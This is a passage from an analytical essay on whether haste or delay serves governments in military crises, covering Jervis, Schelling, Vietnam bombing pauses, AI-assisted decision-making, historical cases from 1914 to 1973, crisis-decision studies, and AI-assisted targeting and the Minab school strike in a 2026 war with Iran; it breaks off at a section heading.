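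The spiral model supports delay if some of the hostility each side sees is really fear and time would let both sides find that out. The first premise is often true, but Jervis set the spiral model beside a deterrence model, in which trouble starts when an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak. A concession that would calm a frightened government encourages a greedy one. Historians have commonly used 1914 to illustrate the spiral and the 1930s to illustrate the failure of deterrence, and Jervis didn't think either model was right in general. A government therefore has to know what kind of rival it faces before it can predict the effect of waiting, and it may have misjudged that rival.

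The second premise is weaker still. Jervis found that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. He didn't regard this as simply irrational, because nobody could interpret ambiguous reports without some prior idea of what was going on, and scientists do the same. But it means a false belief can survive a great deal of evidence. Information arrives bit by bit in a slow crisis, and Jervis suggested in his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people absorb contradictory information into an existing image more easily when it comes this way than when it comes all at once.

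Suppose a president thinks it 80% likely that a rival is preparing an attack, which is odds of 4:1. On each of the next ten days, the president sees a sign that is 1.5 times as likely if the rival is merely frightened as it is if the rival is preparing an attack. Together, the ten signs should lower the president's estimate to about 6%.

| How the president treats the ten signs | Belief in an attack after ten days |
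| --- | --- |
| Weighs each one correctly, or all together | 6% |
| Dismisses each one as too weak to matter | 80% |
| Suspects tricks, and takes each as 1.2 times as probable before an attack | 96% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same ten days of delay can correct a false belief, preserve it or harden it. Much depends on whether somebody eventually looks at the evidence together and asks how it would look if the rival were afraid. It helps to write down beforehand what each theory predicts, because afterwards almost anything can seem to fit. Software could do the comparison well, but it could also repeat the third row's mistake very quickly if its designers had built the suspicion in.

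### Schelling on pauses and limits

Schelling's case for restraint rests on bargaining and has little to do with learning. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." Hurting people changes their behaviour only if they expect more pain and can avoid it by giving way. An attacker who destroys everything on the first day has nothing left to threaten. Coercion depends on the force still in reserve, so restraint is useful even to a government with no humane motives.

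Limits also let enemies communicate without talking. In the Korean War, each side could see that the other was leaving certain areas alone and that nobody was using nuclear weapons. Schelling thought that such limits hold best when they are simple and conspicuous, such as stopping at a river or using no nuclear weapons at all. A limit like "a moderate amount of bombing" gives an opponent nothing definite to match. A pause also sends a message, since it shows the opponent that the pain can stop.

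In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling also explained why a pause has to end. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from crossing a line, and it can stay in force for decades. Compellence, his word for making an opponent *do* something, needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". The deadline is hard to set because the opponent can't comply in time if it's too short and has no reason to comply if it's too long.

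All this assumes that the opponent understands the message. Schelling sometimes sounded confident that it would. Delmar, in *The Big Fist*, quotes his view that the American raid on North Vietnamese naval installations in 1964 was a communication that Hanoi and Beijing would receive "with high fidelity". Yet he described bargaining in an all-out war as "inherently frantic, noisy, and disruptive", in the passage from which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) takes its title. RAND's *Review of Arms and Influence* criticizes him on other grounds, saying that he considered only persuasion through violence and so left out the most relevant options. An opponent that understands the message may also need an offer it can accept.

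### The bombing pauses in Vietnam

The American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968 is a fair test of these ideas, though scholars dispute how much Schelling influenced it. An account published by History News Network says that President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's approach. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on the website of the former defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg, finds the threats and bombing of 1964 and 1965 very similar to the models of Schelling and of another strategist, Herman Kahn. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* reports that Schelling advised a senior Pentagon official on the campaign, but that his exact role is unclear and he later denied any direct influence on American policy.

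In May 1965 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for about five days and tried to send Hanoi a message through the North Vietnamese embassy in Moscow, which returned it. On the day the bombing resumed, Hanoi's representative in Paris approached the French foreign ministry about terms for talks, but Washington heard of this only afterwards. Five days was too short for a government under attack to decide by committee whether the offer was genuine.

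The next pause lasted 37 days, from Christmas Eve 1965 to the end of January 1966, and Johnson sent envoys around the world to publicise it. Meanwhile American troops kept arriving in South Vietnam, and the North repaired its roads and moved supplies south. Hanoi called the pause a trick and had some grounds to, because McNamara had recommended a pause partly to prepare public opinion for a larger war. In February 1967 the British and Soviet prime ministers tried to turn a holiday truce into a settlement, but Washington hardened its terms halfway through and gave Hanoi less than a day to answer.

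On March 31, 1968, Johnson stopped the bombing of most of the North without setting an end date, and announced that he wouldn't run for re-election. Hanoi agreed to contacts within three days. This fourth attempt looks like a success, but the Tet Offensive had already shaken American support for the war, and Hanoi may have been responding to that rather than to the halt. The talks lasted until January 1973, and there was much more bombing during that time.

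George's requirements explain fairly well why the short pauses failed, since the Americans gave Hanoi too little time and contradicted their own signal. They don't explain why the 37-day pause failed. Hanoi had enough time to respond but still refused, because it wanted to unify Vietnam and the Americans were asking it to stop trying. A pause can help convey an offer without making it any more attractive. The long pause also let supplies reach the South, and each failed pause gave those who wanted heavier bombing a new argument.

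### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Recent writers have applied some of these ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck carries missiles. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue that AI makes prediction easier and so increases the demand for judgement, because the two are used together, just as a fall in the price of bread increases the demand for butter.

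In the rule for waiting, software may estimate p, the chance that a warning is true, but a more accurate p doesn't settle how much worse it is to bomb a family than to lose a launcher. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the usefulness of AI to depend on the data and on the difficulty of the judgement:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clear goals** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
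| **Difficult judgement** | People and software together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

If a commander can say in advance exactly what should happen in each case, one judgement can govern thousands of automated actions. Commanders can seldom do this in war. In October 1950, Truman gave MacArthur orders on how to respond to Chinese troops, and they were badly out of date within a month.

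Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will simply make wars faster. If software gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, perhaps by poisoning the data, hiding among civilians so that attacking any target is morally disputed, or trying to split an alliance over what the rules should be. They speculate that wars could then become longer and less decisive. This fits a little awkwardly with the rapid strikes of recent campaigns, but a war can open quickly and still become slow and inconclusive. In their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they argue that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war.

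Their scheme needs a reasonably clear distinction between prediction and judgement. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects that distinction to blur because tired officers rely on the machine and governments fear that a rival will automate first. A ranked list of targets already reflects somebody's view of what matters. Johnson therefore thinks that confining AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects. Like Boyd's defenders, he considers orientation more important than speed.

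Some of Johnson's case is out of date. He describes AI largely as static software that is trained for narrow tasks and fails in unfamiliar situations, but general-purpose models now handle many unfamiliar problems well. Brenner's narrower claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) holds up better. He argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but won't end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing and adversaries will fake some of the rest.

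Johnson's better argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. Perrow called a system complex when its parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and tightly coupled when a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled ones need a fast response directed from the centre, and an organisation can't easily have both. On this reasoning, a wait between detection and strike has value even if nobody expects new evidence about the target and the software is very capable, because it allows time for a fault in the software or the data link to appear.

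The most recent of these critics, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (November 2026) that officers acquire *coup d'œil* by making judgements themselves, and that AI takes this practice away in three ways. Officers get used to deferring to the machine. Headquarters that use the same models share those models' blind spots. Designers build political choices into the software, where commanders can't see them and nobody has to answer for them.

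If this is right, delay by itself loses much of its value, as it does in Talbert's triage trap. The evidence is weaker than the argument, though. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. That is striking deference, but it doesn't show that a commander's skill decays over a career. Software could also build that skill by giving officers simulated crises to practise on. Most of the remedies Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose would take few resources anyway: officers would write down their reasoning, colleagues would have to challenge it, and headquarters would keep the ability to work without the machine.

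### Whether delay rewards aggressors

The general objection to all four arguments is that aggressors don't wait while a government thinks. They take a province, dig in and choose the next move. Clausewitz had watched Napoleon do this to the old monarchies of Europe, and he wrote "Woe to the cabinet" that brings "a shilly-shally policy" to a war with an enemy who obeys no law except his own force.

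Part of the answer, as with Phua's four questions, is that a government can hurry some actions and delay others. It can reinforce a border within hours and still take a week to decide whether to bomb the enemy's capital. Clausewitz expected a defender to act as well as wait. In the chapter *Defence of a Theatre of War*, he says defence combines waiting with a decision, and elsewhere he calls it a shield made of blows. If the enemy besieges a fortress, the defender must relieve it before it falls.

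A state can even give up the initiative on purpose. The United States kept troops in West Berlin who could never have stopped the Soviet army. They were there so that any attack would kill Americans, which left Moscow to decide whether to start a war. Schelling regarded this as a strong position because the side that must move next must also accept the risk.

Surprise gives an attacker the best chance of making a defender's delay fatal. In *The Relations of the Offensive and Defensive to Each Other in Strategy*, a chapter republished by HackerNoon, Clausewitz grants that strategic surprise often ends a war at one stroke, but says it requires the defender to make a great and unusual error. Dispersing aircraft, hiding reserves and keeping a second headquarters make that error less likely and give commanders more time to decide.

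The objection still holds in some cases. When an enemy seizes ground that will be much harder to retake next month, each day of waiting adds to D, the harm from delay. If the enemy is greedy rather than afraid, as in Jervis's deterrence model, it will probably see visible inaction as weakness. And if a government is known to wait 24 hours before every response, an enemy has a reason to plan an operation it can finish in 20 hours.

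Clausewitz served with the Russian army in 1812, when it retreated for months in front of Napoleon and abandoned Moscow. The delay benefited Napoleon at first, but the French then lost most of their army. To gain that time, Russia surrendered hundreds of miles of its own territory. Estonia, for example, doesn't have that much territory to give up, so it and its allies would have to make far more of their decisions before an attack began.

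## Past crises: what haste and delay did

Arguments for haste and for waiting both depend on guesses about how people behave under pressure. Historians know several past crises well enough to check some of those guesses. The table compares six cases, or groups of cases.

| Case | Time available | First belief | What later information showed | What waiting cost or saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
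| July 1914 | Five weeks, but hours for the last decisions | Austria-Hungary could punish Serbia without a general war | Russia would fight | Austria-Hungary lost sympathy by waiting, then cut diplomacy short |
| Cuba, 1962 | About six days | An air strike was the obvious answer | Far more Soviet troops and nuclear weapons on the island | Avoided an attack, but the missiles came closer to readiness |
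| False missile warnings, 1979–83 | Minutes | Possibly a nuclear attack | Test data, a bad circuit, sunlight on clouds | Avoided a catastrophic mistake at little cost |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About seven minutes | An Iranian fighter was attacking | A climbing airliner | A short wait saved nobody |
| France, 1940 | Days, then hours | The Germans would need over a week to cross the Meuse | They crossed on the fourth day | Lost the best chance to contain the crossing |
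| Israel, 1973 | About ten hours after the last warning | Egypt would not attack | Egypt and Syria attacked together | Cost lives and ground, but helped keep American support |

### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on June 28, 1914, and most of Europe's great powers were at war by August 4. Governments moved slowly for most of those five weeks, then quickly. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, then allowed 48 hours for the reply. By the last week, rulers were answering each other's telegrams overnight.

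Serbia accepted most of the demands. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, read the reply on July 28 and thought it removed any reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war that day, although its army could not invade for about two more weeks. Its foreign minister hurried mainly to forestall mediation. The declaration did not help the army, and it left diplomats less time.

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, looked for signs of pressure in the messages leaders wrote during the crisis, using content analysis (sorting statements by topic and counting them). He expected that as stress rose, leaders would mention time more often and think more about the immediate future than the distant one, and the messages largely fit this. Leaders also tended to write that their own government had no choice while assuming their enemies could still stop, so each left it to the other side to back down.

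Holsti's count suggests that leaders felt rushed, but it can't show that they would have chosen peace with another week. People write more about deadlines when the deadlines are close, and a minister who has decided to fight has good reason to say he was forced into it.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed railway timetables for the outbreak of the First World War. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation left Germany less time. German troops also had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising, so Germany could hardly mobilise and then wait at the border, as Russia could.

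Other scholars give the timetables less weight. FPRI's *The Outbreak of the First World War* argues that Austria-Hungary and Germany attacked to achieve political ambitions as well as to follow their war plans. Levy, a political scientist, concludes that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, and that leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. Rulers could also interrupt the plans, at least briefly. Nicholas II of Russia called off general mobilisation on the evening of July 29, but his ministers and generals changed his mind the next day. On August 1 Wilhelm held his troops at the Luxembourg border for some hours because he thought Britain had offered to stay neutral.

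The timetables therefore seem to explain why war was so hard to stop in the last few days, but not why governments had accepted the risk of it by then. Austria-Hungary's early slowness may have done harm too. Much of Europe sympathised with it just after the murder, and some historians think that a quick, limited attack on Serbia in early July might have stayed local, though nobody can test that.

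### Cuba, October 1962

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He and many of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. They had time to reconsider because, as George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the plane had found the missiles before they were ready to fire. This early detection was lucky, because officials had decided on September 10 to avoid flying over western Cuba. If they had kept to that decision for a few more weeks, Kennedy would have faced working missiles.

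Kennedy (1962), in *Television and Radio Interview*, recalled two months later that about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had often changed their views. He doubted that they would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. Several members of Congress who first saw the evidence on the following Monday suggested a different course, and Kennedy thought they would probably have come to agree with the decision if they had had five days to consider the alternatives.

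Kennedy was not a neutral judge of his own success, but some of the reasons people changed their minds during those days are on record. According to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, the CIA wasn't sure it had found all the missile sites, and it hadn't. The idea of a surprise attack also reminded people uncomfortably of Pearl Harbor. The heads of the Air Force and the Navy kept pressing for force, but by October 21 Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. One adviser told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the blockade appealed partly because it left open the option of attacking later.

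Later information made the delay look even wiser. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons it could have used against an invasion. This shows how much an early strike would have risked, but Kennedy's advisers did not know it at the time, so it is not evidence that they decided well.

The deliberation during the Cuban Missile Crisis was narrower than its admirers suggest. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the work of the psychologist Clark McCauley, who argues that the group quickly agreed on a tough military response, with little debate, and then spent its time deciding which kind. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further, arguing that faulty premises guided the group throughout.

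Waiting also carried risks. By October 27 more missiles were nearly operational, and a Soviet crew had shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. An adviser told WGBH that the hawks gained influence that day, and that Vice President Lyndon Johnson compared the situation to a rattlesnake that you hit before it can strike. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and his secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The quarantine met several of George's requirements for crisis management, since it used little force and left room for a reply, but Kennedy also made Khrushchev an offer he could accept.

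Kennedy did not conclude that slower decisions are generally better. In the same interview he complained that his officials had taken many weeks to answer a Soviet note after his 1961 meeting with Khrushchev, and said that without a push from the president "you can wait while the world collapses". He also recalled that his advisers had all agreed before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and that they had been wrong.

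### The false missile warnings

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, wrongly reported a huge Soviet missile launch. An official report held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, traces the alarm to a test scenario that accidentally entered the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that radar sites reported no missiles.

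The best-known story about that alarm may be wrong. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled an assistant, William Odom, waking him with a call at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 missiles. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his account that he was a minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he heard it was a false alarm. But Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether the 3 a.m. call took place, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a smaller alarm, in which a report of a single submarine missile off Oregon left Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

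The records for June 1980 are much better. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine missiles on their way. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to Carter, gives the rest of the timing:

- Within two minutes, with 200 missiles on the display, the command ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
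- After six minutes, the display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After twelve minutes, a display at the Pentagon began to show 200. It later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already.
- After 33 minutes, the command ended its alert. Real land-based missiles would probably have landed by then.

A faulty circuit had been putting 2s in place of zeros in a routine message that NORAD sent to check its lines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that officers at every command post recognised the data as false within minutes, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the pattern of launches made no sense, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The rule for waiting favours delay in a case like this, because the officers had a second source of evidence that did not depend on the faulty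 circuit and could start engines without committing anyone to war.

Even so, a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because a formal conference had started and takeoff was part of the procedure. The first repair also failed, and the error recurred on June 6. The new software did not catch it at once, and bomber crews started their engines again.

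Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess possible threats to North America. Four led to a higher-level conference, and none led to the final level, which would have brought in the president. One of the four concerned real Soviet missiles, fired in a training exercise. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at each step.

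They were less sure that the officers would have spotted real missiles in time if stray data had come first. The defense secretary also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a true one. The Air Force nevertheless added a small delay. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he usually had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first.

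On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. US-Soviet relations were terrible because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to report and no independent confirmation yet. He called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

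Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain. His reasoning was good, but it would have failed against a small first salvo meant to kill the Soviet leadership. It's also unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, missiles from the *Vincennes* hit an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off. The ship's crew spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats. Someone identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and crew members then reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing steadily, as an airliner would.

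The captain, Will Rogers, had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited until it was about half that distance away. The extra time didn't help because he spent it listening to reports from people who shared the same mistake. The ship's computers had the correct altitude throughout, so a ten-second check of the display would have helped more than another minute of listening. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

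Faster data sorting could have helped here, for example by flagging where the crew's reports differed from the radar data. But the ship already had Aegis, and its correct data did not reach the captain in a form he used.

### France, May 1940

French commanders in 1940 expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium. They thought an army advancing through the wooded Ardennes would need more than a week to bring up its guns and cross the river Meuse. French pilots reported long columns of vehicles in the Ardennes, but headquarters discounted the reports. The Germans crossed at Sedan on May 13, the fourth day of the campaign, using bombers in place of much of the artillery.

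That evening a French corps commander ordered a counterattack while the Germans on the far bank still had almost no tanks. The general assigned to lead it waited for written orders, and his force did not move until the next morning. By then, German tanks were crossing. Later on May 14 a second general received an armoured division for another attack. He decided the division wasn't ready and spread its tanks along a defensive line.

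The French high command was no quicker. Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, worked from a château outside Paris that had no radio. On May 19 he finally proposed cutting off the German spearhead. The government replaced him that day. His successor, Maxime Weygand, cancelled the plan, toured the front and then issued a similar plan about three days later. By then the Germans had reached the English Channel.

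The advocates of speed are right about Sedan, where most of the delays were unplanned and nobody used them to learn anything important. The second general had a better case for waiting, since a hurried attack with badly supplied tanks might also have failed, but each hour helped the Germans more than it helped him.

The worst French mistake, though, was made quickly. On the first day of the campaign, Gamelin sent his best mobile forces, including the army that had been his main reserve, into Belgium and the Netherlands under a plan made months before. When Winston Churchill asked him on May 16 where the strategic reserve was, he answered that there was none. Deciding faster after that would have helped little, because he had few forces left to move.

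### Israel, October 1973

In 1973, Israel's military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, but no war came. When Egyptian and Syrian troops massed in the autumn, intelligence officers attributed the buildup to exercises and Syrian fears.

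In the early hours of October 6, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would start that day around sunset. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for full mobilisation and for an air strike on Syria before the attack. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted a smaller mobilisation and no strike. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large mobilisation but refused the strike because she feared that the United States would not help Israel if it seemed to have started the war.

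Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., roughly four hours earlier than the source had said. On the Golan Heights, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones until reserves arrived. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The late mobilisation was the clearer mistake. Calling up reservists for nothing would have cost money and goodwill, whereas being without them was disastrous, so even a modest chance of war justified calling them up days earlier. (Mobilising might also have alarmed Egypt and Syria, but they had already decided to attack.)

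Meir's refusal to strike first is easier to defend. The United States began a large airlift of weapons on October 14, and Israel needed it. Nobody knows whether Washington would have withheld the weapons if Israel had struck first. Nor is it clear how much the strike would have achieved, since Soviet-made missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft in the first days of the war. Meir accepted a military loss for an uncertain political gain, and she probably gained more than she lost. A government with less territory to lose or no powerful ally might reasonably have struck first.

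### Studies that rate many crises

Anyone can pick cases to favour speed or delay, so some researchers have rated a whole set of crises by the same criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They scored each for seven symptoms of bad decision-making:

1. The group considers too few alternatives.
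2. It does not think through its objectives.
3. It fails to re-examine the option it prefers.
4. It fails to reconsider options it has rejected.
5. It searches poorly for information.
6. It favours information that supports its existing view.
7. It makes no plans in case things go wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

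None of the seven symptoms is defined by time, so a well-prepared group could avoid them all in an afternoon, while a badly led one could show them all even over three months. The result therefore supports careful decision-making, and supports delay only to the extent that care takes time. The sample is also small, and with 19 cases a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

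Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the study against the Cuban crisis, the best documented of the 19, and found that newer evidence made its sources look incomplete. If the sources were inadequate for Cuba, they were probably worse for crises that historians had studied less. Welch also objected to the study's criteria and conclusions. An article by Herek and colleagues on the Cuban case immediately followed his in the same issue.

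In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) again tested the link between process and outcome, using 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 whose outcomes were rated by 21 foreign policy experts. They looked separately at the situation, including stress and time limits, at how the group was organised, and at how it handled information. The last two were significantly related to outcomes. Stress and time limits mattered very little, either for outcomes or for how well the group handled information. Their later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extends the approach to 39 cases across nine administrations.

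If short deadlines hardly matter, a government gains little by adding days to a crisis and would do better to improve its meetings. But the study covers decisions that groups of officials had time to discuss. It can't show that a group decides as well in five minutes as in five days, because nobody convenes such a group that quickly.

Hindsight probably inflates the link between process and outcome in all these studies, just as it swayed the ratings of the heart operation. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, see the same danger in research that starts from a failed decision and looks back for faults. Having different people rate process and outcome helps, but the process raters still read histories written by people who knew how each crisis ended. If Khrushchev had refused to back down, historians might now criticize Kennedy's six days of discussion as indecisive.

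Governments may also follow a better process when a crisis is easy, which would produce the same pattern even if process made no difference. Suppose 80% of easy crises and 30% of hard ones end well, whatever the government does. If governments follow a careful process in eight of ten easy crises and two of ten hard ones, careful governments will succeed about 70% of the time and careless ones about 40%. Researchers can try to adjust for difficulty, but with 19 or 31 cases they can't adjust for much, and they would have to rate difficulty in hindsight.

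Wars that didn't happen are hard to count. Every false nuclear alarm in the archives is one that people caught, so the archives can't show how often people would miss one. There may also be no crisis to study when a government checks a doubtful report and quietly drops it, or reinforces a border so quickly that its rival decides not to attack.

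## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the closest yet to a real test of the argument that the faster side wins. American forces used the Maven Smart System from the start and hit targets at a remarkable rate. On the first morning they also destroyed a primary school. The evidence is patchier than for the older crises because the Pentagon has not published its investigation of that strike and most of the detail comes from anonymous officials speaking to reporters.

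### What Maven did

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, and its early software looked for objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

In the Iran campaign, Maven's most basic job was to put reports from many kinds of sensor on one map (data fusion). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was already drawing on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that before such software his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that even the best computer vision is useless if analysts must switch between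 eight disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026).

Maven also ranked targets. Its computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in an image, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could then ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the software could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

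Finally, it proposed ways to strike. A user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

Anthropic's language model Claude did some of this work, such as answering analysts' questions in ordinary English. An unnamed official cited by CSIS said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that requires defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

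Accounts differ on how large a role the software played in selecting targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide. Both accounts could be accurate, because an officer can make every decision and still choose only from the software's list, as in Talbert's triage trap.

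### The pace of the strikes

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. Maven supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). The speedup he described was in sifting data, and he added that people always make the final decision to shoot. He didn't say how long those decisions took.

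Cooper also put the total at more than 5,500 targets by that day, which makes it possible to estimate how the pace changed.

| Period | Targets hit (approximate) | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days | 4,500 | 410 |
| Next 26 days | 7,500 | 290 |

The daily rate fell by about 70%, presumably for reasons other than slower software. The first day's strikes could draw on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The figure of 1,000 therefore partly reflects long preparation, like Subutai's ten years of spying. CSIS calls that figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't give the earlier number.

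The Americans later seem to have run short of targets. Trump reportedly said on March 11 that there was "practically nothing left to target". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press reports that Cooper told the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

### The strike on the Minab school

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Its building had once been part of the base. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, recounts that by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

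An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but reportedly noted it in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database for developing targets, according to a letter from 25 Democratic senators that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July. Analysts reportedly reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported on March 11 a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had used this outdated data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, to produce the coordinates for the strike. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

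Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders had bypassed notices in critical databases warning that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The notices included repeated instructions for staff to re-verify the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

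Military experts told Semafor that people would normally have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It's unclear whether anyone did.

On the morning of February 28, the school began sending its pupils home because the war had started. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. At about 11:20 a missile hit the school, and a second followed less than a minute later, according to a teacher who survived. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, also cites a Red Crescent doctor who recalled that staff had moved some children to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that room. Some reports describe three missiles.

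The more carefully documented death tolls are close together. Airwars identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. The Minab prosecutor announced a final figure of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. A UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The higher figures mostly come from early or less detailed counts. They include at least 165 civilians in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and at least 175 people in the senators' letter. Iranian state media reported 168, which some outlets treat as the total, while Cohen treats it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. The prosecutor described 168 as an earlier total that investigators had since lowered, so Cohen's higher count is probably wrong.

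### Explanations of the mistake

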